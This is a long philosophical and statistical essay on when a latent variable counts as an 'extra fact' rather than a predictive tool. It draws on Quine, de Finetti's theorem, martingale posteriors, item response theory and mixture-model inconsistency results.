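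If "habit strength" also refers to some change in the animal's nerves, the theory could be false even if the equation fits perfectly. The observed laws must hold for the theory to be true, but they aren't enough to make it true. For example, physicists can derive the law that a gas's pressure times its volume is constant (at a fixed temperature) from the hypothesis that gases consist of tiny moving particles, but they can't derive the existence of the particles from the law.

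MacCorquodale and Meehl require only that an intervening variable be convenient, but they think a hypothetical construct ought to be true, or at least compatible with what neighbouring sciences have found. In their view, Freud's libido fails this test. Freud first uses the word as a harmless name for a set of sexual needs, but he later describes libido as flowing, getting dammed up and turning into anxiety, although the nervous system has no structure through which it could flow.

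"Surplus meaning" is close to Demski's "extra fact", but the 1948 distinction is between kinds of concept, while Demski's is between attitudes toward a variable. D isn't a function of the symptoms in the model the two doctors share, so it isn't an intervening variable in the strict sense for either of them. The doctor who uses D as a predictive tool has the same kind of concept as the electron but doesn't believe in it. MacCorquodale and Meehl call this attitude "as if". They accept that science can advance that way, though they doubt that Hull thought of his hidden processes as mere shorthand.

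### Quine's criterion

*On What There Is* (Quine, 1948) gives the usual philosophical test for ontological commitment. A theory is committed to the existence of whatever its variables must be able to refer to for its claims to be true. "Variables" here means the variables of logic, which function like the word "something". Someone who says that there is a prime number between 1000 and 1010 is therefore committed to the existence of numbers. Saying that some dogs are white commits a person to white dogs, but not to a further thing called whiteness.

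Quine's slogan for ontological commitment was that to be is "to be the value of a variable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ontological Commitment* caution that the slogan can mislead because it doesn't mention a theory. Quine's test identifies what must exist if a theory is true, and the theory may be wrong.

By this test, a doctor who says "Some patients have D" is committed to the existence of patients, some of whom have D, but not to D as an additional object. Similarly, saying that some dogs are white doesn't commit anyone to whiteness as an object. The doctor would be committed to D as an object if she said that there is a condition that produces the three symptoms. Demski's definition requires only that patients with the same symptoms can really differ, so it is less demanding about objects than the phrase "ontological commitment" suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia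 of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* distinguishes a theory's ontological commitments from its "ideological" commitments, which are the concepts it can express. An extra fact about patients may involve only an ideological commitment.

Quine also describes how to avoid unwanted commitments. A biologist who says that some species can interbreed seems committed to species as entities until she finds a way to restate the claim without them. A doctor can avoid a commitment to D in the same way as long as she talks only about symptoms, because any claim about how often the patterns occur can be restated using the marginal distribution, which doesn't include D. But if she says that one patient with the pattern 110 has D and another with the same pattern doesn't, she can't restate that claim in terms of their symptoms.

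According to the entry, the test applies first to theories, and to people through the theories they accept. So it matters whether the doctor accepts the joint distribution or only its marginal, though her calculations may look the same either way.

Quine would probably have resisted a sharp line between practical reasons and reasons for belief. He thought that reasonable people accept an ontology much as they accept a scientific theory, by choosing the simplest scheme that fits their experience. In his view, even pennies are posits that bring order to scattered glimpses and sensations. If he is right, a person who first adopted D because it made her model simpler may have had a reason to believe in it, so her adopting it for simplicity doesn't show that D is only a tool.

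### A variable that varies but that nobody believes in

The slice sampler's height, the random number drawn beneath the bar for a symptom pattern, is a hard case for the definition. A symptom pattern doesn't determine the height, so the height is logically independent of the symptoms, just as D is. Given the pattern, the height is much harder to predict than D.

Yet the statistician who runs the sampler does not believe in the height as an extra fact. The computer stores a number for it at each step, but that is a fact about the computer. Logical independence within a model is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an extra fact. The agent must also believe the whole joint distribution, not only the marginal. The statistician believes only the marginal, which gives the eight probabilities for the patterns, and uses the joint distribution of pattern and height to sample from it.

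Believing in a latent variable as an extra fact changes which questions a person thinks have answers. If a colleague asks whether the height of the last patient with 111 was above 0.1, someone who treats the height only as a predictive tool can report what the program drew, but she doesn't think the patient had a real height that could differ from it. A doctor who believes in D thinks that the same patient either has D or doesn't, and puts the probability that the patient has it at 98.5%. She also knows how she would use a reliable test for D if someone invented one. For a patient with two recorded symptoms and no record of the third, a positive result would raise her probability for the third to 0.8.

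They would also react differently to changes in the model. If the statistician doubled the height of every bar on the chart, the probabilities of the patterns would stay the same, and she would not have changed her mind about anything. If the doctor lowered her probability of D for a patient with pattern 110 from 0.8 to 0.5, she would have changed her mind about that patient, even if she adjusted the rest of the joint distribution to keep every prediction about symptoms the same.

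This added condition is arguably circular, since holding a joint distribution as one's belief already involves thinking that its possibilities are real. It doesn't explain belief in D in terms of anything more basic. But it does identify what the two doctors disagree about. They can agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about how many states of the patient the table describes.

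### The temperature of an ideal gas

John Wentworth, whose post on values and latent variables prompted Demski's, gives a harder case. It uses the standard model of an ideal gas, with the probabilities read as a Bayesian's degrees of belief. The model has one latent variable, the temperature T. Given T, the particles' velocities are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance proportional to T. Even a Bayesian who learns the exact velocity of every particle doesn't quite know the temperature.

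With n particles moving in three dimensions she has 3n numbers. Let S be the temperature at which the model's variance would equal the average of their squares. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the probability of the velocities is

ln P(velocities | T) = −(3n/2)(ln T + S/T).

The log-likelihood is highest when T equals S. If T differs from S by a small fraction r, so that T = S(1 + r), the log-likelihood is lower by about (3n/4)r². The likelihood is therefore approximately a bell curve in r with a standard deviation of √(2/(3n)), and any reasonably flat prior leaves that curve almost unchanged.

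For 100 particles the relative spread is about 8%, so a gas that seems to be at 300 kelvin could easily be 24 kelvin warmer or cooler. For 10²² particles, roughly the number of molecules in 0.4 litres of air, the spread is about 8 parts in a trillion, which is too small for any instrument to detect but is not zero. Only the particles exist in this simplified world, so the Bayesian has nothing left to observe.

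Wentworth distinguishes three things that someone might mean by the uncertainty about a variable:

- **It is about the physical world.** Perfect knowledge of that world, or of some part of it, would remove the uncertainty. D is like this if it is an infection that a good enough test would find.
- **It is about some other world, possibly an imaginary one.** Perfect knowledge of *that* world would remove it.
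- **Some of it is irreducible.** No observation of any world would remove all of it.

He thinks irreducible latent variables are the ordinary case for realistic minds, and that temperature is a clear example. He proposes that we can always read such a variable as a fact about a fictional world. For the gas, we can imagine a computer program that stores a number called temperature and uses it to generate the particles' velocities. In that world, the temperature has an exact value that an observer could look up. The real particles then represent the fictional gas, and questions such as what it means for the temperature to change have answers within the fiction.

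This does explain how people can reason sensibly with a variable that nothing in the world determines. A physicist who works out what would happen if T rose by ten degrees can reason correctly about the imagined program, and her conclusions about the velocities will hold for the real gas to the extent that the model is accurate.

It has two weaknesses as an account of what she believes. First, it applies to every latent variable, including the slice sampler's height, since we can imagine a world in which patients have heights. So it can't distinguish the variables she believes in from those she merely uses. Second, it leaves open which fictional world she is supposed to consider. The velocities are compatible with a program whose temperature is 300 kelvin and with one whose temperature is slightly higher, and nothing in the real gas determines which is the right one. Quine made a similar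 complaint about merely possible objects when he asked how many possible men are standing in an empty doorway. If somebody ran the program, the temperature would be definite, but it would then be a physical fact about a computer.

Philosophers also dispute whether one can talk about fictional things without being committed to their existence. Some, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Meinongians, hold that we can refer to things that do not exist, such as Sherlock Holmes. Quine's followers regard this as a refusal to admit one's commitments. The physicist can avoid the dispute by prefacing everything she says about T with "according to the model", but then she is no longer claiming that T is an extra fact about the gas.

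She could instead *define* temperature by the average energy of the particles, which makes it a function of the velocities, like the score in the clinic. This removes the uncertainty, but local independence no longer holds exactly. Once the total energy is fixed, a particle that moves faster leaves less energy for the others. The squares of any two velocity components then have a correlation of −1/(3n − 1), which is about −0.003 for 100 particles and negligible for a real gas. The dependence is much stronger with the clinic's score. Among patients with exactly one symptom, having the first symptom rules out the second, and the correlation between them is −1/2.

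Or she could decide that the simplified world leaves something out. Real gases sit in containers. If T is the temperature of the walls with which the gas has been exchanging heat, then it could have been slightly different while the particles had exactly these velocities, and it is an extra fact in the full sense. (The walls are made of particles too, so someone could ask the same question about them.)

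If someone rejects both options and maintains that only the particles exist, her joint distribution contains more possibilities than she thinks the world does. By the definition, T is then a predictive tool for her, even if she has no other way of thinking about the gas and sincerely reports being uncertain about its temperature. If Wentworth is right that this is the ordinary case, many of the variables people reason with, including some they care about, may be predictive tools too.

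## Whether using a latent-variable model commits a Bayesian to the variable

A physicist who uses the temperature T of an ideal gas without believing it is real can seem inconsistent. She assigns probabilities to T and reports her uncertainty, so it is fair to ask what she is uncertain about. Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that this kind of position is very hard to hold for the reflective models psychologists use for measurement, in which test answers depend on a latent variable. They concluded that these models make little sense unless the variable is real.

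### The realist argument

The view that a latent variable is only a score rests on the physicist Percy Bridgman's idea that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which we measure it. Suppose a test has three questions, a, b and c. Scoring a and b is a different operation from scoring b and c, so on his view the two pairs must measure different things. Nobody could then claim that all three questions measure one thing, or even ask whether they do. But psychologists ask this constantly, and adaptive tests, which give different people different questions, depend on those questions measuring the same thing.

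Someone might say that the variable is only a tool for prediction or for summarising data. Borsboom and colleagues reply that she then has no principled reason to weight the answers as the model recommends, because the weights come from a theory in which the variable produces the answers. This reply seems weak if she wants predictions, since she can choose whichever weights predict best.

The next premise is about error. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test and a psychologist concludes that he is more intelligent. The model implies that she could be mistaken and gives the probability of a mistake. But she can be wrong about their order only if John and Jane really have positions on the variable.

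Borsboom and colleagues think that a Bayesian is committed to the variable having a true value even more explicitly than a non-Bayesian is. Her prior distribution over the variable's possible values totals 1, so she is certain that it has one of them. In the clinic, the doctor assigns a probability of 0.5 to D being present and 0.5 to D being absent, which leaves no probability for there being no such thing as D.

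The last premise concerns the assumption statisticians make, when they fit and test a model, that the model is true. An anti-realist can replace "true" with "fits everything observable". But a model with one latent variable sometimes fits exactly as well as a model with two correlated ones. The anti-realist would then be estimating a correlation between two variables under an assumption that, for her, is equivalent to there being only one. Saying that all models are false doesn't help either, because a model can misdescribe the variable only if there is a correct description.

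They admit that the odd correlation need not trouble the anti-realist, because she never believed in either variable. They concede that they have shown only that realism is the natural reading of what researchers do, not the only one, and they leave it to their opponents to supply another. Another reading had been available to Bayesians since 1937, at least for some latent variables.

### De Finetti's theorem

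The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought probabilities should concern only things people can observe. He considered a coin's unknown bias too "metaphysical", so he looked for an assumption about the tosses alone that could replace it.

He assumed *exchangeability*. A person regards a sequence of tosses as exchangeable if the probability she gives to any series of results depends on the number of heads and not on their order. For example, she gives HHT, HTH and THH the same probability. She doesn't have to think that the tosses are independent, so seeing several heads can lead her to expect more.

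Suppose that she regards the tosses as exchangeable however long the sequence continues. According to de Finetti's theorem, there is then exactly one probability distribution Π over the numbers θ from 0 to 1 such that, for every particular series of n results with k heads,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dΠ(θ).

The right-hand side is what she would have calculated if she had believed in a bias θ, used Π as her prior for it, and taken the tosses to be independent given θ. So she gets a latent variable and local independence without having assumed either. She is also certain that the fraction of heads will converge to some limit, and Π is her distribution for that limit.

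The idea of the proof is fairly simple. Imagine N tosses, of which K are heads. Every order of those K heads is equally probable, so the first few tosses are like balls drawn from a bag of N balls, K of them marked "heads", without putting any back. If the bag is large, failing to put the balls back makes almost no difference. Say 60% of the balls are marked. The probability that the first two are both marked is

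- 0.3333 with 10 balls,
- 0.3576 with 100 balls,
- 0.3598 with 1,000 balls,

and it approaches 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.6. With a large enough N, then, the first n tosses are practically independent, each with probability K/N of heads. She doesn't know K/N, so she averages over it. As N grows, the error disappears and her distribution for K/N turns into Π. (A full proof also has to show that this distribution converges.) Throughout the proof, θ is a fraction of tosses. It never has to be a property of the coin.

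### A coin and an urn

Suppose a Bayesian believes in the coin's bias and starts with a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, her probability for heads on the next toss is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 8/12.

Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. This is called a Pólya urn. After 7 red draws and 3 black ones, it contains 8 red balls and 4 black ones, so the probability that the next draw is red is also 8/12.

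The agreement holds for entire sequences too. To find the urn's probability for any particular order of 7 reds and 3 blacks, multiply the ten drawing probabilities. The numbers of red balls contribute 1 × 2 × … × 7, the numbers of black balls contribute 1 × 2 × 3, and the totals in the denominator are 2 × 3 × … × 11. The order doesn't matter, and the result is

(7! × 3!)/11! = 1/1320 = ∫ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ,

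where the integral is the coin's probability for the matching order of heads and tails. Someone who sees only a list of results could never tell which device produced it.

But the urn has no bias, because it always starts with the same two balls. Its fraction of red balls eventually settles down, and is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, but the draws determine where. A Bayesian could assign exactly the right probabilities to the draws by using a uniform prior on a "bias", even though that prior would add up to 1 over the values of something that isn't in the urn.

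The long-run fraction will have a value, so a realist could correctly answer that the prior is still about something. But that value is a fact about the draws rather than a further fact that explains them.

The coin and the urn do differ under intervention. If someone deliberately picks the red ball on the first draw and then follows the usual rule, the urn contains two red balls and one black one, and the probability of red on the next draw is 2/3. If someone places the coin heads up on the table, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2. The theorem uses only the probabilities of observed sequences, so it can't establish whether a bias or an urn produced them, but it shows that a Bayesian can make the predictions without deciding which one did.

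### Where the theorem stops

De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that could continue without limit. Suppose someone draws both balls, without replacement, from a bag containing one red and one black. Red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable, but no distribution over θ, the chance of red, can reproduce them. Two reds never occur, so the average of θ² must be zero, and θ must be 0 with certainty. Since two blacks never occur either, θ must also be 1 with certainty, which is a contradiction.

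More generally, uncertainty about a shared θ cannot make the draws negatively correlated, because the covariance between any two of them equals the variance of θ. But the two balls have a correlation of −1. The correlation among n exchangeable draws can be as low as −1/(n − 1), so negative correlation is impossible only if the sequence of exchangeable draws can be extended without limit.

For a long but finite sequence, this limit is mostly a technicality, as the calculation with the bag suggests. In the clinic, it matters more what the sequence consists of. If the doctor regards her patients as exchangeable, a version of the theorem for more than two outcomes gives her a distribution over tables of the eight pattern probabilities. These tables correspond to the marginal distribution and don't include D. To derive D in the same way, she would need an endless sequence of symptoms from a single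 patient.

### Uncertainty about missing observations

The theorem suggests that uncertainty about a parameter is uncertainty about observations nobody has made yet. In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) turn this idea into a method of inference. They argue that a researcher with data on the entire population would know the parameter exactly, so she is uncertain only because some of the data are missing.

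They rely on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. An ordinary Bayesian can draw a value of the parameter directly from her posterior distribution. She can also do it without drawing a parameter at all:

1. Use the data so far to predict the next observation, and draw an imaginary observation from that prediction.
2. Add it to the data as if it were real, update the prediction, and repeat.
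3. When the imaginary record is long enough, calculate the parameter from it.

According to Doob's theorem, both procedures give the same distribution in the limit, under fairly mild conditions. This is because her estimate of the parameter is a *martingale*, meaning that on average the next observation does not change it. A martingale of this kind always converges, although its limit can differ each time she repeats the procedure.

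We can do this for the coin after 7 heads in 10 tosses by simulating a Pólya urn that starts with 8 red balls and 4 black ones. In about 89% of very long runs, the final fraction of red is above one half. A Bayesian who believes in the bias, and started with a uniform prior, takes 89% as the probability that the coin favours heads, while one who doesn't believe in the bias can use the same number as the probability that heads will be in the majority in the long run.

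Fong and colleagues demonstrate the method with ten numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The prior for the centre is a bell curve around 0, and after the ten numbers the posterior has a mean of 1.84 and a standard deviation of 0.302. They then repeatedly extend the data with 1,000 imaginary observations. If the first is 3, the estimate of the centre rises from 1.84 to 1.94, and if it is 1, the estimate falls to 1.77. Later observations change it less and less. Across runs, the final estimates have a standard deviation of 0.300 and closely match the posterior distribution.

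A researcher who derives the posterior from predictions can specify those predictions directly, without starting from a prior and a model of the data. The predictions must satisfy a condition, such as a martingale condition, that makes the distribution of the imagined data converge. Fong and colleagues call the result a *martingale posterior*. One advantage they list is that researchers don't have to state beliefs about parameters that may not correspond to anything in the world.

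The predictions don't need to be exchangeable from the start, either. In *Martingale Posteriors from Score Functions* (2025), the missing observations become exchangeable only in the limit. Other researchers have extended the approach to finite mixture models, according to *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026). *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) uses it to sort cases into groups. Both problems resemble the clinic's, where D divides the patients into two groups.

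I think using the method still requires believing in D, but the same is not true of the clinic's other unknowns.

The share of patients with D, and the symptom rates with and without it, are parameters of the population. If the latent-class model is right, we could determine them exactly from an unlimited supply of patient files. Even then, we could not determine whether a particular patient with the pattern 110 has D, because the probability that he does would still be 80%.

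Fong and colleagues briefly discuss models like this, where every unit has its own hidden value, and they count those hidden values as the missing observations. The researcher fills them in first for the units she has seen, then for endless further units, and calculates what she wants to know from the completed list. So the method replaces the population's parameters with future data but keeps each patient's hidden variable. A realist would say the procedure fills in facts that are missing from the files. An anti-realist could still say the hidden values are only part of a calculation, like the latent numbers in data augmentation, but appealing to future patients doesn't help her here.

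### Endless tests

Treating a patient's or a test-taker's latent variable as de Finetti treated the coin's bias requires infinitely many observations of that one person. Exchangeability is also usually too strict an assumption, because some test questions are harder than others, and a person is more likely to get the easy question right and the hard one wrong than the reverse.

Ellis and Junker (1997), in *Tail-Measurability in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, replace exchangeability with weaker conditions. They consider an infinite sequence of test items and ask when a single latent variable can account for the answers. The answers must be locally independent given the variable, and people with more of it must tend to score higher on every item. The variable must also be *tail-measurable*, which means researchers could estimate it as accurately as they liked from the sequence, even after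 discarding any finite number of items.

They prove that such a variable can be constructed exactly when the answers meet two conditions:

- **Conditional association.** Among people who match on their answers to some of the items, scores on the remaining items never have a negative relationship.
- **Vanishing conditional dependence.** Any finite set of items becomes independent as one takes more and more of the other answers into account.

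Both conditions concern only the answers. If a vocabulary test has an endless list of words and we know how someone did on 10,000 of them, we should learn almost nothing about her answer to one further word from her answer to another. The second condition fails for a questionnaire like Bollen's, in which one answer directly influences the next.

Their companion paper, *A characterization of monotone unidimensional latent variable models* (1997), draws the parallel with de Finetti. Someone who judges coin tosses to be exchangeable can use a model with an unknown bias, and someone who judges test items to be positively associated and increasingly redundant can use a model with one latent dimension. Exchangeable yes-or-no answers meet both conditions, so the coin is a special case. The latent variable is unique only in an ordinal sense, which roughly means the answers determine people's order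 on it but not the distances between them.

Junker's *Conditional Association, Essential Independence and Monotone Unidimensional Item Response Models* includes among its minimal requirements for a useful latent variable that it can be estimated consistently from the answers. If a variable meets this requirement, an infinite sequence of answers would determine its value, so an anti-realist can identify the variable with a function of those answers.

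This gives her a reply to the first premise of the realist argument. Questions a and b, and questions b and c, can both be samples from the same endless list, and both pairs can be used to estimate the same function of that list. This gives a meaning to "one dimension" and to adaptive testing. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, takes this approach, arguing that an infinite domain of items defines an attribute uniquely. The premise works against someone who identifies the variable with the score on a particular finite test, but not against McDonald.

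This reply has two problems. First, real people answer at most a few hundred questions, so the rest of the endless test consists of answers they would have given. It isn't obvious that infinitely many hypothetical answers are less metaphysical than intelligence. Second, someone has to decide which items belong on the test. A realist can include the items that intelligence influences, but an anti-realist needs another rule, and a different rule might define a different attribute.

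Recovering a variable from endless observations does not show that it is only a summary of them. Endless weighings would reveal an object's mass to any desired accuracy, but most people would still say that the mass explains the weighings. *Reflective measurement models, behavior domains, and common causes* (2013) asks whether a latent variable can be both a score on a whole domain and a common cause of the answers, which the theorems do not rule out.

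If the clinic could check endlessly many symptoms with the usual probabilities, it could tell whether a patient has D, because the fraction present would approach 0.8 in patients with D and 0.2 in the others. One doctor could define D as having a long-run fraction of 0.8, while another could take the fraction as a sign of an infection. They would agree about every probability. But the clinic records three symptoms, and a human body doesn't have endlessly many, so the first doctor's definition refers to observations that nobody could make.

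### Using a model without believing it

An anti-realist can also keep the latent variable without believing in it. In 1980, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen distinguished between accepting a theory and believing it. Someone who accepts a theory uses it to explain and predict but believes only that it is *empirically adequate*, meaning that it agrees with what we can observe.

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended a related attitude to Bayesian statistics in 2013. They expect a statistician's model to be wrong somewhere. She works out its consequences, compares data simulated from it with the real data, and revises it where the two disagree. She treats the posterior probabilities as consequences of the model's assumptions, not necessarily as her own beliefs about the world.

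Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, applies van Fraassen's distinction to psychological tests. His main opponent is the philosopher S. Brian Hood, who had already weakened the 2003 argument. Hood agreed that a researcher can choose a reflective model as a hypothesis and stay agnostic about its latent variable. But Hood also made three claims on the realist side:

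- Testing the hypothesis is pointless unless evidence could, in principle, justify a belief in unobservable things.
- Estimating people's abilities makes sense only for someone who believes that the abilities exist.
- If researchers wanted only a good fit, they would have no reason to prefer reflective models, since formative ones can capture the data too.

Peterson replies with the example of a 12-item questionnaire about needs at work, which 1,200 people answered. Depending on which rule of thumb a researcher follows, she ends up with a model that uses all 12 items or only 6. Both models pass the usual tests of fit. On one common measure of error, where anything up to 0.08 counts as acceptable, they score 0.058 and 0.019. Peterson treats the models as incompatible, and argues that if a good fit could justify believing that a model is true, it would justify believing both, which is absurd.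 Peterson concludes that a good fit can justify only a belief in a model's empirical adequacy.

This argument shouldn't persuade a Bayesian. She can divide her probability between two incompatible models without believing either outright, and a model can pass a threshold for fit without being probable. It also isn't clear that the models are incompatible, since one leaves out half of the items.

Peterson's answer to the claim about estimation is better. A researcher can estimate an ability on the supposition that it exists. In the 1850s the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, later known as Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's motion. An astronomer who doubted that Vulcan existed could still have worked out where it would have to be. (There turned out to be no such planet.)

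Realists have an older objection, which Borsboom and colleagues take from Grover Maxwell, that someone who treats a model as a mere tool can't explain why it works. The demand for an explanation is reasonable, but the explanation doesn't have to involve the latent variable. A model with a latent bias predicts the Pólya urn perfectly, and the rule for adding balls explains its success.

Realists also have to be selective about which parts of a model they believe. Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, describes a researcher who assumes that general intelligence follows a bell curve. This can't be exactly true, because there aren't enough people to fill out the curve. She can believe in intelligence while merely accepting the curve, so a realist already uses van Fraassen's distinction between belief and acceptance within a single model. Borsboom also notes that an anti-realist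 who merely accepts the variable itself loses the explanation that usually motivated the theory.

### Which premises survive

Putting a prior on a variable doesn't show that the modeler believes the variable exists. Probabilities add up to 1 over the values of any variable in a model, including the slice sampler's height, which nobody believes in. The doctor's 0.5 and 0.5 are probabilities *given the model*. If she doubts that D exists, she can coherently give its existence a probability of, say, 0.6. Her own probabilities are then 0.3 that the patient has D, 0.3 that D exists but he doesn't have it, and 0.4 that D doesn't exist.

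The premise does apply to a doctor who adopts the model's probabilities as her own. If she would bet on D at even odds, with no provision for cancelling the bet if the condition does not exist, she has not allowed for that possibility.

The premise about error holds up best, because a person who is wrong must be wrong about something. But she may be wrong about the next toss, the long-run fraction of heads or the answers to further questions, so the possibility of error doesn't by itself require a hidden fact. It does require one if she thinks she could still be wrong after all the observations have been made. We could ask the doctor whether her 80% for a patient with the pattern 110 would still be a probability of something if no further symptom or test could ever bear on it. If she says yes, she believes in D as an extra fact, but if she says the question would then have no answer, she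 is using D as a predictive tool.

The physicist who knows the velocity of every particle in her gas is in this situation. On Fong and colleagues' reading, her remaining uncertainty about T would concern the velocities of further particles, but the gas has none. If she says that T describes what further particles would have been like, she has to believe in facts about particles that don't exist. Otherwise she has nothing left to be wrong about, and her distribution for T is only a step in the calculation.

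## What a good fit shows about whether the variable exists

The model with D fits the clinic's files, but this is weaker evidence that D exists than it sounds, because any set of files would fit a model with some latent variable. A doctor who believes in D as an extra fact will probably cite the fit to defend her belief.

### A hidden variable for any data

Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When are probabilistic explanations possible?*, proved that a hidden variable can make a finite set of two-valued variables, such as symptoms that are present or absent, independent of one another if and only if the set has a joint distribution.

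If the hidden variable exists, averaging over its values gives a joint distribution, which proves one direction. For the other direction, Suppes and Zanotti construct the hidden variable from the data. In the clinic, it would have eight values, one for each symptom pattern, with the same probabilities as the patterns. If its value is "110", the first two symptoms have probability 1 and the third has probability 0. Each value determines all three symptoms, so they are trivially independent given the hidden variable.

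The same construction would work if the clinic recorded whether each patient was left-handed, owned a dog and was born on an even date. Suppes and Zanotti themselves call their variable artificial and of limited scientific interest. Like the score, the variable is a function of the symptoms, so it adds no facts about the patient.

Showing that *some* variable produces local independence therefore does not support the doctor's claim. Her claim has content only because she says more about D, for instance that it has two values rather than eight.

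### Coin tosses that pass for a test

Even a fairly restrictive model can fit when there is nothing for it to measure. The Rasch model, which psychologists use for tests, gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and says that

P(correct answer) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)).

In 1978 Bob Wood had people toss coins and treated the results as answers to test questions. According to Borsboom and colleagues, the tosses fit the Rasch model perfectly. Coin tosses are a special case of the model. If everyone has the same value on the latent variable, ability, and every question has a difficulty equal to that value, each answer is correct with probability 1/2.

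In *Wood's coin-tossing article*, an online discussion among measurement researchers, Bramley (2011) reports repeating the exercise with simulated tosses. The model fitted again, but the software gave a *reliability* of zero. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's estimated positions that reflects real differences between them rather than noise. Bramley concludes that a good fit is necessary but not sufficient for a meaningful scale.

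The clinic would pass this further check. If its three symptoms were independent, the variance of the score would be 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The actual variance is 1.29, and a common estimate of reliability is then

(3/2) × (1 − 0.75/1.29) = 0.63.

But a reliability above zero shows only that the symptoms tend to occur together, which the doctor already knew from the files. Anything that made them occur together would also produce a reliability above zero. In the discussion that Bramley started, Paul Barrett recalls fitting the Rasch model to all 90 questions of a personality questionnaire. The procedure rejected about half of them. The rest fitted a single scale fairly well, although they were a mix of questions about psychoticism, extraversion, neuroticism and social desirability.

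### Types or degrees

Even if the doctor is right that something hidden connects the symptoms, she may be wrong about whether it is a set of types, as in a *latent profile model*, or a continuous factor. Borsboom and colleagues report David Bartholomew's result that a model with p profiles gives the same means, variances and covariances as a model with p − 1 continuous factors. Nobody could therefore use those statistics alone to distinguish the "Big Five" dimensions of personality from six types of person.

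For two profiles the result takes only a few lines. Let a share π of people belong to the first type, and let δᵢ be the difference between the two types' averages on variable i. With local independence within each type, the covariance of two variables is

Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = π(1 − π) δᵢ δⱼ.

In a model with one factor of variance 1, where variable i has weight λᵢ, the covariance between variables i and j is λᵢλⱼ. Setting λᵢ = √(π(1 − π)) δᵢ makes the two formulas equal for every pair, and adjusting the noise can match the variances. With more profiles, the argument relies on the fact that p points lie in a space of at most p − 1 dimensions, just as three points always lie in a plane.

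The models can still differ in other respects. For example, two types that are far apart produce two humps in the distribution of scores, while a bell-shaped factor usually produces one. In the clinic's case, however, even the complete table doesn't help. Replace D with a "severity" that follows a standard bell curve, and let each symptom appear when

0.732 × severity + noise > 0,

where the noise is independent for each symptom and has a variance of 0.464. Any two symptoms then occur together with probability 0.34, and all three with probability 0.26. All eight patterns have exactly the probabilities they had with D. A doctor who believes that patients either have the condition or don't, and a colleague who believes that everyone has it to some degree, could read the files forever without settling the matter.

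A fourth symptom of the same kind would distinguish these two models. The model with D predicts that 20.6% of patients would have all four symptoms, while the model with severity predicts 21.2%. But the colleague could then give severity a different distribution, and one with two narrow peaks would be hard to distinguish from D.

### Good predictions and the wrong number of groups

Good predictions and plenty of data may not be enough for a model to get even the number of hidden groups right. Biologists often need such a number. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) describes a study that used genetic data from 216 impalas to work out how many distinct populations there were, partly to help conserve a rare subspecies.

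A popular tool for this is the *Dirichlet process mixture*, which assumes infinitely many components that could each produce observations. Its prior for which observations share a component is the Chinese restaurant process, which the latent-cause theory of fear also uses. Because the model assumes the number of components instead of inferring it from the data, researchers estimate how many components have produced at least one observation so far. They call these components *clusters*.

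Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, study a Dirichlet process mixture applied to data drawn from one standard bell curve. The model's components are bell curves of the right width, and only their centres are unknown. As the number of observations grows, the model's estimate of the overall distribution converges to the truth, but the probability it assigns to there being one cluster goes to zero.

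The proof compares one cluster with two.

1. The prior probability that all n observations share a cluster is 1/n. The prior probability that some group of k observations is separate from the rest is 1/(k(n − k)), which is close to 1/(kn) when k is small. So "all together" and "all but one together" start out about equally probable.
2. Splitting off a few observations hardly harms the fit, because the small cluster gets a centre of its own. Averaged over all the ways of choosing the k observations, the fit gets worse by at most a factor that doesn't grow with n.
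3. Relative to a single cluster, the splits with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on therefore have weights roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. This sum has no upper limit, so with enough data two clusters become as much more probable than one as we like.

Miller and Harrison show, using only the splits with k = 1, that the probability of one cluster can't settle above 0.74. The full sum grows very slowly (the first million terms add up to about 14), which may be one reason the excess tends to be small in practice.

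The predictions stay good because the surplus clusters are tiny. A bell curve that contributes one observation in ten thousand barely changes the overall distribution, but it still counts as a whole cluster. Miller and Harrison prove a more general version for many kinds of component, including bell curves in several dimensions and every standard family of count distributions, in which the probability of the true number of clusters doesn't converge to 1. They attribute the problem to misuse of Dirichlet process mixtures, which are excellent at estimating distributions, rather than to a defect in them. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the inconsistency to the wider class of Gibbs-type process mixtures.

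One remedy is to assume a finite number of components and put a prior on that number. The posterior then converges to the true number, provided the components have exactly the shape the model assumes.

That condition turns out to be essential. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that if the shape is even slightly wrong, the probability of *every* finite number of components goes to zero as the data accumulate. The theorem has two conditions:

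- **The model can get close.** No finite mixture of the model's components equals the true distribution, but some come as near to it as one likes, and the prior gives some probability to those near ones.
- **The components behave reasonably.** Similar parameter values give similar distributions, two different finite mixtures never coincide, and a component whose parameters run off to extremes becomes either very flat or very sharply peaked.

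Bell curves with unknown centres and widths satisfy the second condition. In the proof, the first condition ensures that the posterior concentrates on distributions close to the true one. The second ensures that mixtures of at most k components can't get arbitrarily close to the true distribution, because if a sequence of them converged to it, it would itself be a mixture of at most k components, which it isn't. So as data accumulate, the posterior probability of k components goes to zero for every k.

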